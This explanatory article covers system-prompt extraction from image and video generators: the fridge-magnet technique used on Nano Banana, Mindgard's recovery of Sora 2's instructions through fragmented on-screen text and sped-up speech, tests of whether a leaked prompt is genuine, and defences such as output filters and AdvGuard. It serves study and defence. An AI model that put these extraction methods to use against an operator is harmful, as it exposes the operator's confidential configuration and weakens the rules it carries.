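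To check whether software was rewriting his request, Woolf asked for a picture of fridge magnets that spelled out text from the model's context. He expected the magnets to show the original version if the request had been rewritten. Instead, they showed a set of rules with section headings in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. Woolf had used Google's programming interface partly to avoid the system prompts that consumer websites often add, so if the rules were real, Google had supplied them there too.

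The first picture was hard to read, so Woolf asked for single sections and then for a single rule. In *Nano Banana can be prompt engineered for extremely nuanced AI image generation*, Willison transcribed one of these pictures, which showed a section headed "General Principles". The opening of the first rule is legible, and so are many of the listed banned "buzzwords", including "breathtaking", "majestic" and "Artstation". Other entries are garbled, such as "dfelike" and "ommersive". A warning about using the banned words came out as "YOU WILL BENAZED" in this picture, but Woolf read it elsewhere as a threat of a penalty.

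The text is garbled partly because the picture has too little room for it. Nano Banana makes each picture from 1,290 tokens, and the text that Willison transcribed is roughly 1,350 characters long. Tokens do not correspond to letters one for one, but the model had less than one token per character and also had to draw the fridge. A shorter excerpt leaves more of the picture for each letter.

Readers can still understand the ban on buzzwords despite many such errors because they can guess most of the damaged words. They could not recover a random string, like the one that Serpa and colleagues planted in text models, if even one letter were misdrawn.

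### The tools behind Nano Banana Pro

In February 2026, the blog post *Nano Banana "Base model mode"* reproduced two tool declarations from Nano Banana's successor, Nano Banana Pro, which Google calls Gemini 3 Pro Image. A tool declaration describes, in a language model's context, a program that the model can call. One tool takes a written prompt and an optional aspect ratio, and returns a picture. The other takes the picture's filename and displays the picture to the user.

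The first declaration also contains rules for writing the prompt, and several match the text on Woolf's magnets:

| Subject of the rule | Nano Banana, from the magnets | Nano Banana Pro, from the tool declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Write a "detailed caption" of all visual elements; the list of elements is partly garbled | Almost the same wording, with a complete list |
| Style | A photo unless the request specifies another style; partly garbled | A photo that looks like a real one, unless the request specifies or implies another style |
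| Buzzwords | A long list of banned words, with a warning | No such rule |
| Language | Write in English, but keep requested lettering in its original language; heavily garbled | The same rule, fully legible |
| Editing | No such rule in the transcribed picture | Refer to the user's pictures by filename |

The overlap makes it less likely that either text was invented, although Google has not confirmed them. The differences are also plausible, because a company might add or drop rules between versions.

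If the declarations are genuine, Nano Banana Pro consists of at least two models. Gemini 3 Pro reads the request and writes a caption, a separate image model generates images from the caption, and Gemini then chooses which file to display. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro)* lists a single model that accepts text and images and returns both. The two descriptions are compatible if the product name refers to the whole system.

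The blog post offers some evidence that Gemini and the image model are separate. Its author got Gemini to pass requests to the image model unchanged, and the results differed from the usual ones. In a puzzle about which bucket a ball would fall into, the image model alone was right more often than the complete system, because Gemini's instructions often placed the ball in the wrong bucket. The comparison was informal and used few examples, but a system with only one model would have no such instructions to get wrong.

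Woolf doubted that a rewriter was active in his tests. When he asked for the current text instead of the earlier text, the magnets repeated his own request with only the word "image" missing, and a rewriter would presumably have changed it. But the rules on the magnets are written for a component that writes captions, and they refer to its output as "the rewrite". They also require it to preserve lettering that the user wants word for word. A rewriter that followed this rule could have copied Woolf's request into a caption about magnets, and the picture would have looked the same.

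The rules could therefore have come from the image network's own context, or a language model could have copied them into a caption for a separate image model. A post on Alibaba Cloud's developer site, *Gemini 2.5 Flash / Nano Banana 系统提示词泄露*, supports the second explanation. It reproduces instructions for an assistant to write a tag, which "a separate image generation" model then replaces with a picture. But the post does not explain how its author obtained the text, and the instructions may belong to a different version of the product from the one Woolf tested.

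### Which models can draw their instructions

The original Stable Diffusion could not have produced Woolf's magnets, because its text encoder, CLIP, does not carry out instructions and the operator has no separate place for a system prompt. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures and their captions, and it accepts 77 tokens, or about two sentences. If a user asked the model to show the text before the caption, there would be no such text, and the model would probably draw generic lettering.

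Such a model can still draw words that software has added to the caption. DALL-E 2 also relied on CLIP, and signs in its images revealed additions to the prompt but not the rule that produced them.

Nano Banana, by contrast, accepts 32,768 tokens, and Google Cloud gives a limit of 65,536 for Nano Banana Pro, which leaves ample room for instructions. For these to appear in an image, the model must also follow the request to depict them. Attempts to make OpenAI's Sora 2 show its instructions as encoded images failed, for example.

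These leaks become more informative as models get better at rendering text. DALL-E 2 could reveal a word or two, and Nano Banana revealed a page of rules with many errors. Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* describes the newer model as the company's best for correct and legible text. A model that can render a full page of text correctly could reproduce a system prompt in a few images, and an observer could then compare the exact wording across repetitions.

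An image generator would draw invented text as clearly as real instructions. *Nano Banana "Base model mode"* reports that the complete Nano Banana Pro system, when asked about its identity, gave its name as Alex and a date in October 2023, and suggests that the date fits the knowledge of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much older model.

To keep added words off signs, a rewriter could put them next to the person they describe and state separately what any lettering should read. This wouldn't stop a language model from copying its own instructions into a picture, but an operator could catch those copies by running text recognition on each picture and comparing the result with the system prompt. The comparison would have to tolerate misspellings, since an exact search for "breathtaking" would miss "brettahek", the version on Woolf's magnets.

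## Hidden instructions spoken by a video generator: Sora 2

Running text recognition on every picture would not catch instructions spoken in a video's audio. On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which made short videos with synchronised dialogue and sound effects (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). Six weeks later Mindgard, which sells AI security services, published instructions it had recovered from Sora 2, mainly by transcribing speech in the generated clips.

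Mindgard's *Inside OpenAI Sora 2* (2025), by Aaron Portnoy, is the full account, and Mindgard's *Lights, Camera… Leakage* (2025) is a shorter version for general readers. The company has a commercial interest in showing that AI products leak, but it described the recovered text as "not highly sensitive".

### From on-screen text to speech

Mindgard first asked Sora 2 directly for its instructions, and Sora 2 refused. The company suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to refuse familiar requests of this kind, without giving it a specific rule against disclosure. The recovered text fits this explanation because it contains no such rule, although the text may be incomplete.

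Mindgard then asked for the instructions as text in the video. The text tended to start out fairly legible, but the letters warped, moved or turned into gibberish as the clip played. Long sentences became unreadable almost immediately. Asking for a few characters or a short phrase at a time, spread over many frames, worked better. Mindgard used software to read the frames and pieced the fragments together by hand, with many retries. The result was usually a mixture of correct, probable and unreadable passages.

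Mindgard had the least success with encoded images, which included QR codes, barcodes and grids of grey or coloured squares in which each shade stood for part of the text. Sora 2 drew pictures that looked like valid codes, but a decoder could not recover the instructions from them.

A fragment recovered from the frames mentioned audio transcripts, so Mindgard tried speech. It had Sora 2 read short passages aloud, transcribed the clips and joined the transcripts. Mindgard reports that errors were rare and that speech gave the most accurate recovery of any medium.

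Mindgard published no error rates or numbers of attempts, so this ranking rests on its own judgement. It also tried speech last, when it already knew some of the text. When working with frames, it used the pieces it had to suggest likely continuations, which could lead a model to produce the expected words even if they were not in its context.

According to Mindgard's timeline, the research began on November 3, 2025, and succeeded the same day. On November 4 the company asked OpenAI's security team whether the disclosure was a concern and said it intended to publish. OpenAI replied on November 5 that it knew system prompts could be extracted in general, and asked to see a draft. It acknowledged the draft on November 7, and Mindgard published on November 12. The timeline includes no statement from OpenAI about whether the text was accurate. The recovered text gives the current date as November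 4, a day after the reported success. A server clock in another time zone or further clips made the next day could explain the difference.

### Errors and capacity

Any medium that makes occasional errors will spoil a long passage. If each character has the same chance p of coming out wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that a fragment of n characters is free of errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

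If p is 1%, a 20-character fragment has about an 82% chance of containing no errors, and a 100-character fragment about 37%. The text that Mindgard published has roughly 2,850 characters. A single attempt to draw all of it would contain 28 or 29 errors on average and would have less than a one in a trillion chance of being perfect.

Splitting the text lets an observer keep the clean fragments and ask again for the ones that look damaged, but it does not in itself remove errors. At the same 1% error rate, the 143 fragments needed for the whole text would still contain 28 or 29 errors, spread over about 26 fragments. Obtaining every fragment three times and taking the majority reading of each character helps more, reducing the expected number of errors to below one. This works only if the errors vary between attempts, so it would not correct a word that the model misspells every time.

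Short fragments probably also lower p, because each letter can be larger. *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that generate video with sound, found that models generally rendered requested text successfully when it was short and filled much of the picture, as a film title does.

Speech has a tighter limit on length. At 150 words a minute, a 15-second clip holds about 37 words. The published text has about 420, so it would take at least 12 clips, even if none failed or overlapped. Mindgard saved time by making Sora 2 speak faster than normal and slowing the recording down for transcription. At double speed, a clip would hold 75 words, and six clips would be enough. The real number was probably higher, partly because the text contains field names such as "has_intellectual_property", which counts as one word here but takes as long to say as three.

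Some overlap would also have helped to put the clips in order. Mindgard warns that the order of its text is probably not exactly right.

### Why speech carried text better than pixels

The weakness of on-screen text was its accuracy, since a single frame can hold far more words than a clip can speak. Letters need exact shapes and positions, and a video network has to keep them the same while everything else moves. Mindgard argues that this makes video a worse medium for text than still images. That may be too pessimistic, because an observer needs only one good view of each word, and a 15-second clip at 30 frames per second has 450 frames. Text that is legible in the first second can be read even if it decays later.

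Video models were still poor at rendering text a year later. *VTR-Bench* (2026) measures the word error rate, which is the number of words a model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words requested. The best model tested had a rate of 0.250, or one error for every four words. At that rate, a five-word phrase would be correct about 24% of the time. Kling v3.0 had a rate of 0.979 and Seedance2.5 had 0.641, although both scored about 0.79 for following the rest of the request.

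Spoken words come in a fixed order, and a listener can usually recognise one that is slightly mispronounced. Transcription software also uses patterns in which words tend to follow each other. This repairs many errors but can hide others by replacing a badly spoken word with a different, plausible one, whereas a warped letter in a picture looks wrong. The software could therefore partly explain why Mindgard noticed few errors in speech.

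QR codes and similar images offer no such help. A hundred plain characters take up 800 bits. If each bit had a 1% chance of being wrong, all of them would be right about once in 3,000 attempts. Real QR codes include extra data that lets a scanner repair some damage, but only if that data was calculated correctly. Sora 2 appears to have imitated the look of a code without doing the calculation. People can't read the squares themselves, so they may mistake the picture for a working code.

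Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) compared speech and on-screen text on a larger scale in *Thinking with Video*, though they were studying reasoning, not leakage. They gave Sora 2 questions from standard tests and asked for a video with the solution written out and the final answer spoken. They used GPT-4o to judge the last frame and a transcript of the sound separately. They also tested Alibaba's Wan 2.5, whose interface lets users switch the prompt rewriter on or off.

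| System | Test | Correct in the last frame | Correct in speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.7% | 98.9% |
| Sora 2 | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 67.0% | 92.0% |
| Sora 2 | MMMU (questions with pictures) | 38.3% | 69.2% |
| Sora 2 | MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.1% | 67.3% |
| Sora 2 | SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 53.2% | 44.5% |
| Sora 2 | Average of all 13 tests | 57.0% | 67.8% |
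| Wan 2.5, rewriter on | GSM8K | 78.4% | 31.9% |
| Wan 2.5, rewriter off | GSM8K | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sora 2 was usually more accurate in speech than in writing, except on MMLU and SuperGPQA. The MMLU difference amounts to about one question, since the *Thinking with Video* (2026) supplement gives a sample of only 57, but SuperGPQA had 284 questions and writing was clearly more accurate. The comparison also favours speech, because the audio only had to give an answer while the video had to show the whole solution. In another task, some clips ended in colour bars or a black screen, which would make the last frame useless even if earlier frames were good.

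Wan 2.5 did much better in writing than in speech, so speech does not have an advantage in every video generator. The advantage depends on how well a system reproduces a script, which Sora 2 seems to have done well. In *AVGen-Bench*, Sora 2 scored 74.84 for on-screen text and 88.63 for speech, although the scores measure different things and are only loosely comparable.

### The recovered text

The text opens with "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", followed by the date. The remaining instructions apply only if the user asks for a video. The model must then write metadata for the video, a caption that describes the picture, and a caption that describes the sound, in that order. It should end with a transcript of any speech only if the speech adds something meaningful or the user asks for it. It should also follow requests precisely, even absurd or impossible ones,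 and not make them more normal.

Other rules restrict content. The model must not produce known lyrics or music, whatever the user requests, and should write something new in the same spirit. It should also avoid sexually suggestive content, partial nudity, revealing clothing and copyrighted characters unless the user explicitly asks for them, so these rules mainly stop the model from adding such content unprompted. OpenAI had other safeguards against users who did ask. It reports that in its tests, the filters on finished videos blocked 96.04% of unsafe nudity and sexual content that did not involve a real person's likeness.

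The rest consists of settings. The fixed ones give the clip a length of 15.00 seconds, an aspect ratio of 1.78 (ordinary widescreen) and a rate of 30 frames per second. They also state that the video contains no music, no famous figure and no intellectual property. The captions must agree with these settings even if the user's request does not. Other settings are defaults that the request can override, including no borders, no watermark and no on-screen text. Sora 2's clips could be shorter than 15 seconds, so software may have filled in the length for each request. If so, two users could recover slightly different texts that are both genuine.

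Several sentences look damaged. One begins "Unless specifically and precisely by the prompt", apparently missing a verb, and a rule about characters is ungrammatical. The text also says twice that a transcript is unnecessary. These flaws may be in OpenAI's original text, or they may come from a word dropped in transcription or a mistake in joining two clips.

### Which component held the instructions

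The text, which Mindgard calls Sora 2's system prompt, reads like instructions for a language model that prepares the input for a video generator. A rule about responding normally to other requests would be useless to a network that can only make videos, and so would an instruction to write captions, which are the kind of input such networks receive. The metadata fields also fit this reading. Labels for borders, watermarks and colour grading would be natural descriptions of training clips, and a language model could set them to steer a video network trained on clips labelled this way.

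If so, when the user asked for a video in which someone reads out the text of the conversation, the language model probably copied part of the instructions in its context into the transcript. The video generator would then have performed the transcript like any other script, speaking words that the language model had supplied. This would also help to explain why speech worked so well. Spoken words had their own field in the input. The recovered text mentions no separate field for on-screen lettering, so lettering would have had to go into a general description of the picture.

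OpenAI had used such arrangements before, with DALL·E 3 and the first Sora, which it described as a diffusion model. According to OpenAI, Sora 2's filters scan text that includes captions and audio transcripts, so the kinds of text named in the instructions existed somewhere in the system. However, OpenAI does not say what produced these texts, and software could have written them by analysing the finished video.

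Experiments by Tong and colleagues add indirect evidence. They examined 115 videos in which Sora 2 gave the right answer both in writing and in speech. Only 13.91% showed a fully correct written solution, and 43.48% were unreadable or contained wrong logic. A correct answer after meaningless working suggests that the answer came from somewhere else. When the researchers switched off Wan 2.5's rewriter, its accuracy fell to between 0% and 2% on all three tests, so almost all of its ability to answer came from the rewriter. They suspect the same of Sora 2 but could not check, because it offered no such switch.

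Sora 2's results on visual puzzles are consistent with a language model writing the script before the video is generated. On a set of geometric puzzles that the system could solve by drawing, the majority vote over the frames was correct 40.2% of the time and the spoken answer 28.0%. On another puzzle, the figures were 68% and 12%. A language model writing the script first would have to guess the answer, while the video network could reach it by drawing. Tong and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and poor coordination between picture and sound in a single network might produce a similar gap.

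The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora 2 answers science questions directly in its generated videos* describes an earlier, smaller test by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Sora 2 answered ten difficult science questions by showing a professor who held up the letter of the answer. It scored 55%, while GPT-5 scored 72%. Epoch AI noted that a language model could have rewritten the prompt to include the answer before Sora 2 received it. The Decoder added that nobody had confirmed this for Sora.

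The opening line of the recovered text is weaker evidence of a real system prompt than the list of metadata fields. Many people know that ChatGPT's instructions begin with "You are ChatGPT", so a model inventing a system prompt might well begin the same way. A model can also be wrong about its own identity, as when Nano Banana Pro gave its name as Alex. The metadata fields are harder to explain as imitation because they are specific and suit a video system, though the model could still have invented them.

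The main alternative to a separate language model is a native design, like that of GPT-4o's image generation. One network could have read the instructions, written the captions and then produced the video. The recovered text also fits this design, because it describes a sequence of tasks but not how many networks carry them out. OpenAI calls Sora 2 a video and audio generation model and does not disclose its structure in the system card. A separate language model still seems more likely, given OpenAI's earlier products and the results with Wan 2.5.

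If a separate language model wrote the captions, retraining the video generator would have done little to stop the leak, because the generator was correctly producing speech from the script it received. OpenAI would have had to train the language model not to copy its instructions into a caption or transcript, or check those texts before they reached the video generator.

### Replication and Sora's status in 2026

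No one seems to have published an independent replication. Press coverage mostly repeated Mindgard's account and sometimes made stronger claims. Hackread's *Mindgard Finds Sora 2 Vulnerability Leaking Hidden System Prompt via Audio* described the recovered instructions as the model's "core configuration code", although they are ordinary sentences and a list of settings, not program code.

There is little evidence from voice assistants. Mindgard quotes confidentiality rules from other products, including one that tells GPT-4o mini's voice mode not to refer to its rules even when a user asks. The company does not explain how the rule was obtained or say whether the assistant ever spoke it. A voice assistant should in principle be easier to test than Sora 2, because it can talk for longer than 15 seconds and the tester doesn't have to wait for a video.

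Wan 2.5 and Google's Veo also use a rewriter. Wan 2.5's rewriter turned written problems into clear solution steps for the video model, and Veo's has its own instructions. This doesn't show that either system would reveal its instructions. Wan 2.5's low accuracy in speech suggests that anyone trying the method there might do better with on-screen text.

Sora 2 is no longer available for such tests. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the app, website and programming interface. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to the computing power that Sora consumed. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, Sora reportedly cost about $1 million a day to run, while daily users had fallen from about 1 million at launch to under 500,000. The app and website closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*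 set September 24 as the end date for the programming interface.

The model may return under another company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relays an October 12 report that OpenAI was discussing access to Sora with a start-up co-founded by Bill Peebles, Sora's former research lead. It was unclear whether the start-up would receive the weights. If it did, it could run the video network without OpenAI's other components and test whether the network still produced the instructions.

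## Whether a recovered instruction is genuine, and whether it should be secret

Mindgard's account of Sora 2 includes no confirmation from OpenAI that the recovered text is accurate, and Google has not confirmed the rules on Woolf's fridge magnets. Without an official text, observers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether another attempt produces the same text, whether other people obtain it, whether it appears in a different medium, and whether it predicts how the system behaves.

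### Repeated attempts

A model that copies text from its context should produce much the same text every time, while invented text is more likely to vary. Zhang and colleagues' classifier uses this difference to estimate how much of the true prompt an extraction contains, by comparing it with other extractions of the same prompt. They trained it on 16,000 extractions from known prompts. When the classifier was at least 90% confident in a guess, the guess was correct more than 90% of the time for most models, and about 80% of the time for Alpaca-7B.

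Zheng and colleagues measured agreement for each of their 41 models with a consistency score, which averages the similarity between repeated attempts with the same technique and the similarity between attempts with different techniques. They required a score of at least 0.7. In tests with known prompts, the score correlated at 0.94 with the similarity between the extracted and true prompts. However, they calculated this correlation over the course of multi-turn conversations. If the score and the similarity to the true prompt both rise as a conversation goes on, they will correlate strongly even if a high final score is poor evidence that the final text is accurate.

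A model can also be wrong in the same way every time. Of the 41 models, 11 claimed that a different company had developed them, and six of these never gave the right answer, whichever technique the researchers used. Zheng and colleagues think the models learned the claim in training from text that other companies' models had written. Repetition is therefore good evidence that a model did not invent an answer at random, but the answer may still come from training rather than from the context.

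Answers can also agree with each other more closely than they agree with the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 had a consistency score of 0.874 when its prompt was unknown. When the researchers gave it their own prompt with no protective instruction, the extracted text had a similarity of 0.600 to the original. These figures come from different prompts, so the gap between them does not measure error. Even similarity to the true prompt can hide the loss of its most important parts. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, a protective instruction reduced the score for the prompt's core content more than it reduced overall similarity.

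### Other people and other media

Matching prompts recovered by different people are stronger evidence if those people worked separately. *Gemini 2.5系统提示词泄露*, a user's post on NetEase's Chinese publishing platform, reproduces a long system prompt for Nano Banana and credits it to Jim the AI Whisperer. The Alibaba Cloud post on Nano Banana contains the same phrase about "a separate image generation" model, so the two posts are probably copies of one recovery. Copying also becomes harder to rule out with time, because a later model may learn a published prompt in training and reproduce it without having it in its context.

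The text on NetEase conflicts with the rules that Willison transcribed from Woolf's magnets. Those rules require a detailed caption, whereas the NetEase text allows an assistant not to describe the image at all. Both could still be genuine, because Woolf used Google's programming interface, while the NetEase text seems to come from the Gemini chatbot, which automatically gave the conversation a title. A disagreement counts against a text only if both people tested the same product at about the same time.

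Comparing the text recovered from different media mainly helps to find copying errors, since a letter that a video generator draws badly is unlikely to cause the same mistake in speech. Agreement between media is weaker evidence that a rule is real, because a language model that made up the rule could pass it to both the picture and the soundtrack. Mindgard's recoveries from frames and speech were also not fully independent, because its published request for speech told Sora 2 to start at a phrase Mindgard already had.

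Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison by obtaining the system prompts of several chatbots in languages such as French and Japanese, translating them back into English and checking whether they agreed. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they could also compare the result with a public version of the prompt. The recovered text was the same in several languages, but it lacked three sentences of the public version, including one against stereotyping, and had an extra sentence about not opening links. The public version was nine days older, and Zhang and colleagues thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime. An official text is therefore conclusive only for the period when the operator used it.

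### The colour check for Nano Banana

The person who posted the text on NetEase kept the extraction method secret but offered a test that is supposed to confirm the text. Readers paste the text into Nano Banana and ask for a green image if it matches the model's system instructions, or a red one if it does not.

The value of a green image depends on how often the model would also produce one for a fake. Suppose a text is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and the model returns green for 95% of genuine texts. If it also returns green for 90% of well-written fakes, a green image raises the probability that the text is genuine from 50% to only 51%. If it returns green for 10% of fakes, the probability rises to 90%. The post gives no results for fake texts. Repeating the check would not solve this, because a model that tends to agree with the user's suggestions could produce a green image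 every time.

It is also unclear whether the assistant or the image model would choose the colour. According to the text, the assistant only writes a tag, and a separate image model that has access to the whole conversation makes the picture. The text does not specify whether "conversation" includes the system prompt. If it does not, the image model has nothing to compare the pasted text with. The check is therefore hardest to interpret if the text is genuine, because the picture would then be made in the way it describes.

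Some passages would need checking even after a fair test. Several rules in the text forbid the assistant to refuse a request or judge it morally, and one is labelled "Absolute Final Directive". According to the post, these rules are evidence that Google leaves safety decisions to a later filter. They also resemble what users write to get around safeguards. Because the method is secret, readers cannot rule out that the model repeated part of the author's own messages.

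A better test would use pairs of texts that differ in one rule, with the altered version as plausible as the original. The tester would show the model both versions in random order and ask which one matches its instructions. With 20 pairs, a model that guessed would choose the original 15 or more times only about 2% of the time. A good result would be evidence that the tested rules are genuine for that product at that time, but not that the recovered text is complete.

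### Predictions about behaviour

An observer can also test a recovered prompt against what the system does. Zhang and colleagues used a version of this test to identify the language model behind a service. They gave their recovered prompt to six candidate models and chose the one whose answers were most like 20 answers from the service. They were right for 71.7% of 60 test services, compared with about 17% for guessing. Someone who already knew the model could instead try several candidate prompts to see which one best reproduced the service's behaviour.

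A prediction is more informative if the behaviour would be surprising without the rule. The recovered Sora 2 text specifies 30 frames per second, but this rate is so common that a correct prediction would prove little. The text also has a fixed no-music setting. A tester could have checked this by asking for music, but the absence of music would have had another possible explanation, because OpenAI separately blocked attempts to generate music that imitated living artists or existing works, according to its *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025).

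The text on NetEase forbids the assistant to begin a refusal with phrases such as "I'm unable to create". If refusals often began this way, that would be evidence that the text is not genuine. If none did, that would be weaker evidence that it is genuine, because training could have the same effect. Behaviour can also support the existence of a rule without supporting its exact wording, since many different sentences would produce the same behaviour.

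The most convincing evidence that a recovered instruction is genuine comes from a source other than the model. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, Zheng and colleagues compared part of their extraction with text that someone else had taken from the software package, and found a similarity of 0.94. Two other programming assistants, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, include their prompts in their open source code, and text extracted by the same method had similarities of 0.872 and 0.671 to those prompts, respectively. Someone who saw only the extracted texts would not have known which was more accurate. Commercial media generators usually run on the operator's servers, so outsiders have no software package to inspect.

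### The dispute over secrecy

The security argument for keeping a system prompt secret depends on three premises:

1. The prompt contains rules that limit what users can do.
2. People who know the exact rules can evade them more easily than people who have to guess.
3. No other part of the system reliably enforces the rules.

Each of these has some support. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers sensitive questions in an "educational context". A user who knows about this exception can write a request to fit it. Yang and colleagues found that 0.8% of the leaking applications they examined revealed rules for resisting attacks on the underlying model. They also describe a published vulnerability in Windsurf, a programming assistant, where attackers could use knowledge of the leaked prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and obtain configuration files.

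There is also a commercial argument for secrecy, because a competitor could use a leaked prompt to copy the application, even if nobody uses it to evade a rule. In the study by Yang and colleagues, about 5% of the leaked prompts also revealed material from the application's knowledge base, such as private documents, and 2.9% contained the developer's personal details.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a non-profit organisation for software security, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Users can work out many of the prompt's rules by trying requests and observing the results, so hiding the wording gives limited protection. The guidance therefore recommends storing passwords and API keys elsewhere, and using software outside the language model to check permissions and inspect outputs.

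One of OWASP's examples is a bank whose chatbot has a daily transaction limit of $5,000 in its prompt. If only the prompt enforces the limit, a customer who persuades the chatbot to ignore it can transfer more, but if the bank's payment software enforces it, the customer gains almost nothing from reading it. OWASP also says that some internal rules should stay confidential, which is consistent with its main advice because a developer can keep those rules out of the prompt.

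Some developers publish their prompts. xAI put Grok's on GitHub, and the prompts of Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are public along with the rest of their code. These examples show that a company can operate a product with a public prompt, but they don't show that publication is harmless for every product, and none of the three is an image or video generator. A published prompt lets users see which rules apply to them and gives researchers a text to check extractions against.

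Mindgard replies that OWASP's advice does not match what developers do. Other ways of enforcing rules are poorly defined and take considerable work to build and test, so developers still put the rules in the prompt. Mindgard concludes that developers should protect prompts like other sensitive configuration, and compares a system prompt to firewall rules, which determine what traffic may enter a network.

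This is a reasonable argument for secrecy as a temporary measure, but a weaker one for relying on it. Mindgard would also benefit commercially if developers accepted the argument. Most of the applications that Yang and colleagues tested leaked their prompts, so a rule that works only while it is hidden will probably not work for long. Developers can keep a prompt private and still follow OWASP's advice to enforce important rules elsewhere.

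Sora 2 seems to have enforced some rules, such as those on known music and sexual content, through both its instructions and filters, because OpenAI had separate filters for these subjects. Someone who knew the instructions would still have had to get past the filters. Knowing the instructions would have helped most where a rule had no matching filter, or where the filter often failed.

Neither OWASP nor Mindgard measures how much a leaked prompt helps an attacker. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of testers the same system, showing the prompt to only one group, and counting how often each group broke the system's rules. Companies disagree about how serious the leaks are. When Yang and colleagues reported the leaks they found, Alibaba and Baidu rated them medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI acknowledged the report, but its public policy is that problems with a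 model's behaviour do not fit well in a programme that pays for reports of individual bugs.

### Detecting instructions in speech and pictures

An operator who wants to keep a prompt secret can compare each output with the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter for text models that returned nothing if an answer shared five consecutive words with the prompt. It reduced the success rate of their original attack to 0% for the three models they tested this way, including GPT-4. They then asked three models to write the prompt in an altered form that could be converted back. Alpaca-7B, the smallest, could rarely do this, but Llama-2-chat-70B leaked between 68.0% and 79.8% of the prompts, depending on which collection they came from.

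Speech and lettering are also altered forms of a text, and media generators routinely produce both. A filter that checks only text will miss them, so the operator must first transcribe the soundtrack and run text recognition on the frames. OpenAI already scanned Sora 2's frames and audio transcripts, and a model trained on its content policies checked finished videos.

OpenAI designed these checks to find harmful content. Its published tests cover nudity and sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism, but not disclosure of instructions. In the self-harm tests, the filters blocked 99.70% of unsafe videos and allowed 94.60% of the harmless ones. A voice reading out formatting rules breaks none of the policies tested. Mindgard's clips got through five weeks after the release, so OpenAI either did not compare the transcripts with the system prompt or used a comparison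 that failed.

Such a comparison has an advantage over an attacker because the filter needs to recognise only one part of the text, while the attacker needs all of it. Even if the transcript of a 15-second clip at normal speed had an error in one word out of 20, it would almost certainly contain five correct words in a row. But fast speech could defeat the filter unless the filter slowed the sound down before transcription, as Mindgard did.

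On-screen text is harder to check because it contains more errors. The best model in *VTR-Bench* gets one word in four wrong. At that rate, a ten-word fragment has about a 53% chance of containing the five correct words in a row needed to trigger the filter. A four-word fragment would never trigger it, even if every word were correct. The operator could search for three words instead, but that might block an ordinary clip about film-making for containing "describing the video". Mindgard recommends limiting the length of outputs, but Sora 2's limit of about 15 seconds only made Mindgard work in smaller pieces.

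If a separate language model writes the captions and transcript, a filter can check them before they reach the generator. This avoids recognition errors and the need to generate a video that the filter would block. Checking early does not help catch short fragments or paraphrases of a rule. A check that compares meaning could catch paraphrases, but it might also block harmless outputs on the same subject.

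*PromptKeeper* (2024) describes a method that uses word probabilities, rather than matching words, to detect whether a text model's answer reveals its prompt. The model calculates a probability for each word as it writes. *PromptKeeper* averages the logarithms of these probabilities and compares the result with two distributions estimated in advance, one for answers that reveal nothing about the prompt and one for other answers. A statistical test then determines which distribution fits better, and the operator can adjust how many false alarms to accept.

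When Yang and colleagues tested this method, it reduced leakage scores to about 2.5 out of 10 for two models, but Llama 3.1 still scored 5.85. Ordinary answers scored only 3.99 to 5.57 out of 10 for quality, because answers in realistic applications vary so much that the test flagged many harmless ones as leaks. The method could in principle check a caption or transcript that a language model writes for a media generator, but it could not check a finished soundtrack directly, because a waveform has no probability attached to each spoken word.

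Results for text defences also depend on the attacks. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025), three types of attack succeeded between 45.5% and 93% of the time against four undefended models on one set of artificial prompts. Filtering the output cut these rates to between 0% and 4%. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that such rates could rise again if attackers changed the form of the output.

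Another approach is to examine the requests, so the medium of the output doesn't matter. AdvGuard, the defence in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, first checks each request on its own. It then links the request to the most similar earlier one in the same session, if the two are similar enough, and a classifier examines the pattern of links. A series of requests for successive fragments of the instructions could form a recognisable pattern even if each request looked harmless. In tests on text models, AdvGuard detected between 91.14% and 100% of attacks, wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless traffic, and took about 33 milliseconds per request.

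Even a 3.4% false alarm rate could be a problem for a popular service. If that rate applied to sessions and one session in 1,000 were an attack, AdvGuard would flag about 34 innocent sessions for every real attack. It also keeps a separate history for each session, so it would not connect fragments that an attacker collected through several accounts.

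## Training images and footage that reappear in outputs

Copied training images are harder to find than leaked instructions. An operator checking for leaked instructions has only one text to compare with each output, whereas a generator may have been trained on more than a hundred million images. Generators also seldom reproduce an image exactly, so the number of copies researchers report depends on how much difference they allow between an output and the original.

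### How close a copy must be

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, a paper usually cited under Nicholas Carlini's name, set a limit on the distance between two images. If a and b each consist of d colour values, scaled from 0 to 1, the distance is

√(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² ÷ d)

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" counts a training image as extracted if an attacker who did not have it could make the model produce an image at a distance of 0.15 or less from the original. Saving a picture as a fairly compressed JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on average. The model reproduced the paper's opening example, a portrait from Wikipedia, at a distance of 0.031.

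This limit excludes recognisable likenesses that do not closely match a training image. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, they got a convincing one, but it did not count as a copy because it was more than 0.3 away from every training image. People may still object to a model that can generate their faces on request.

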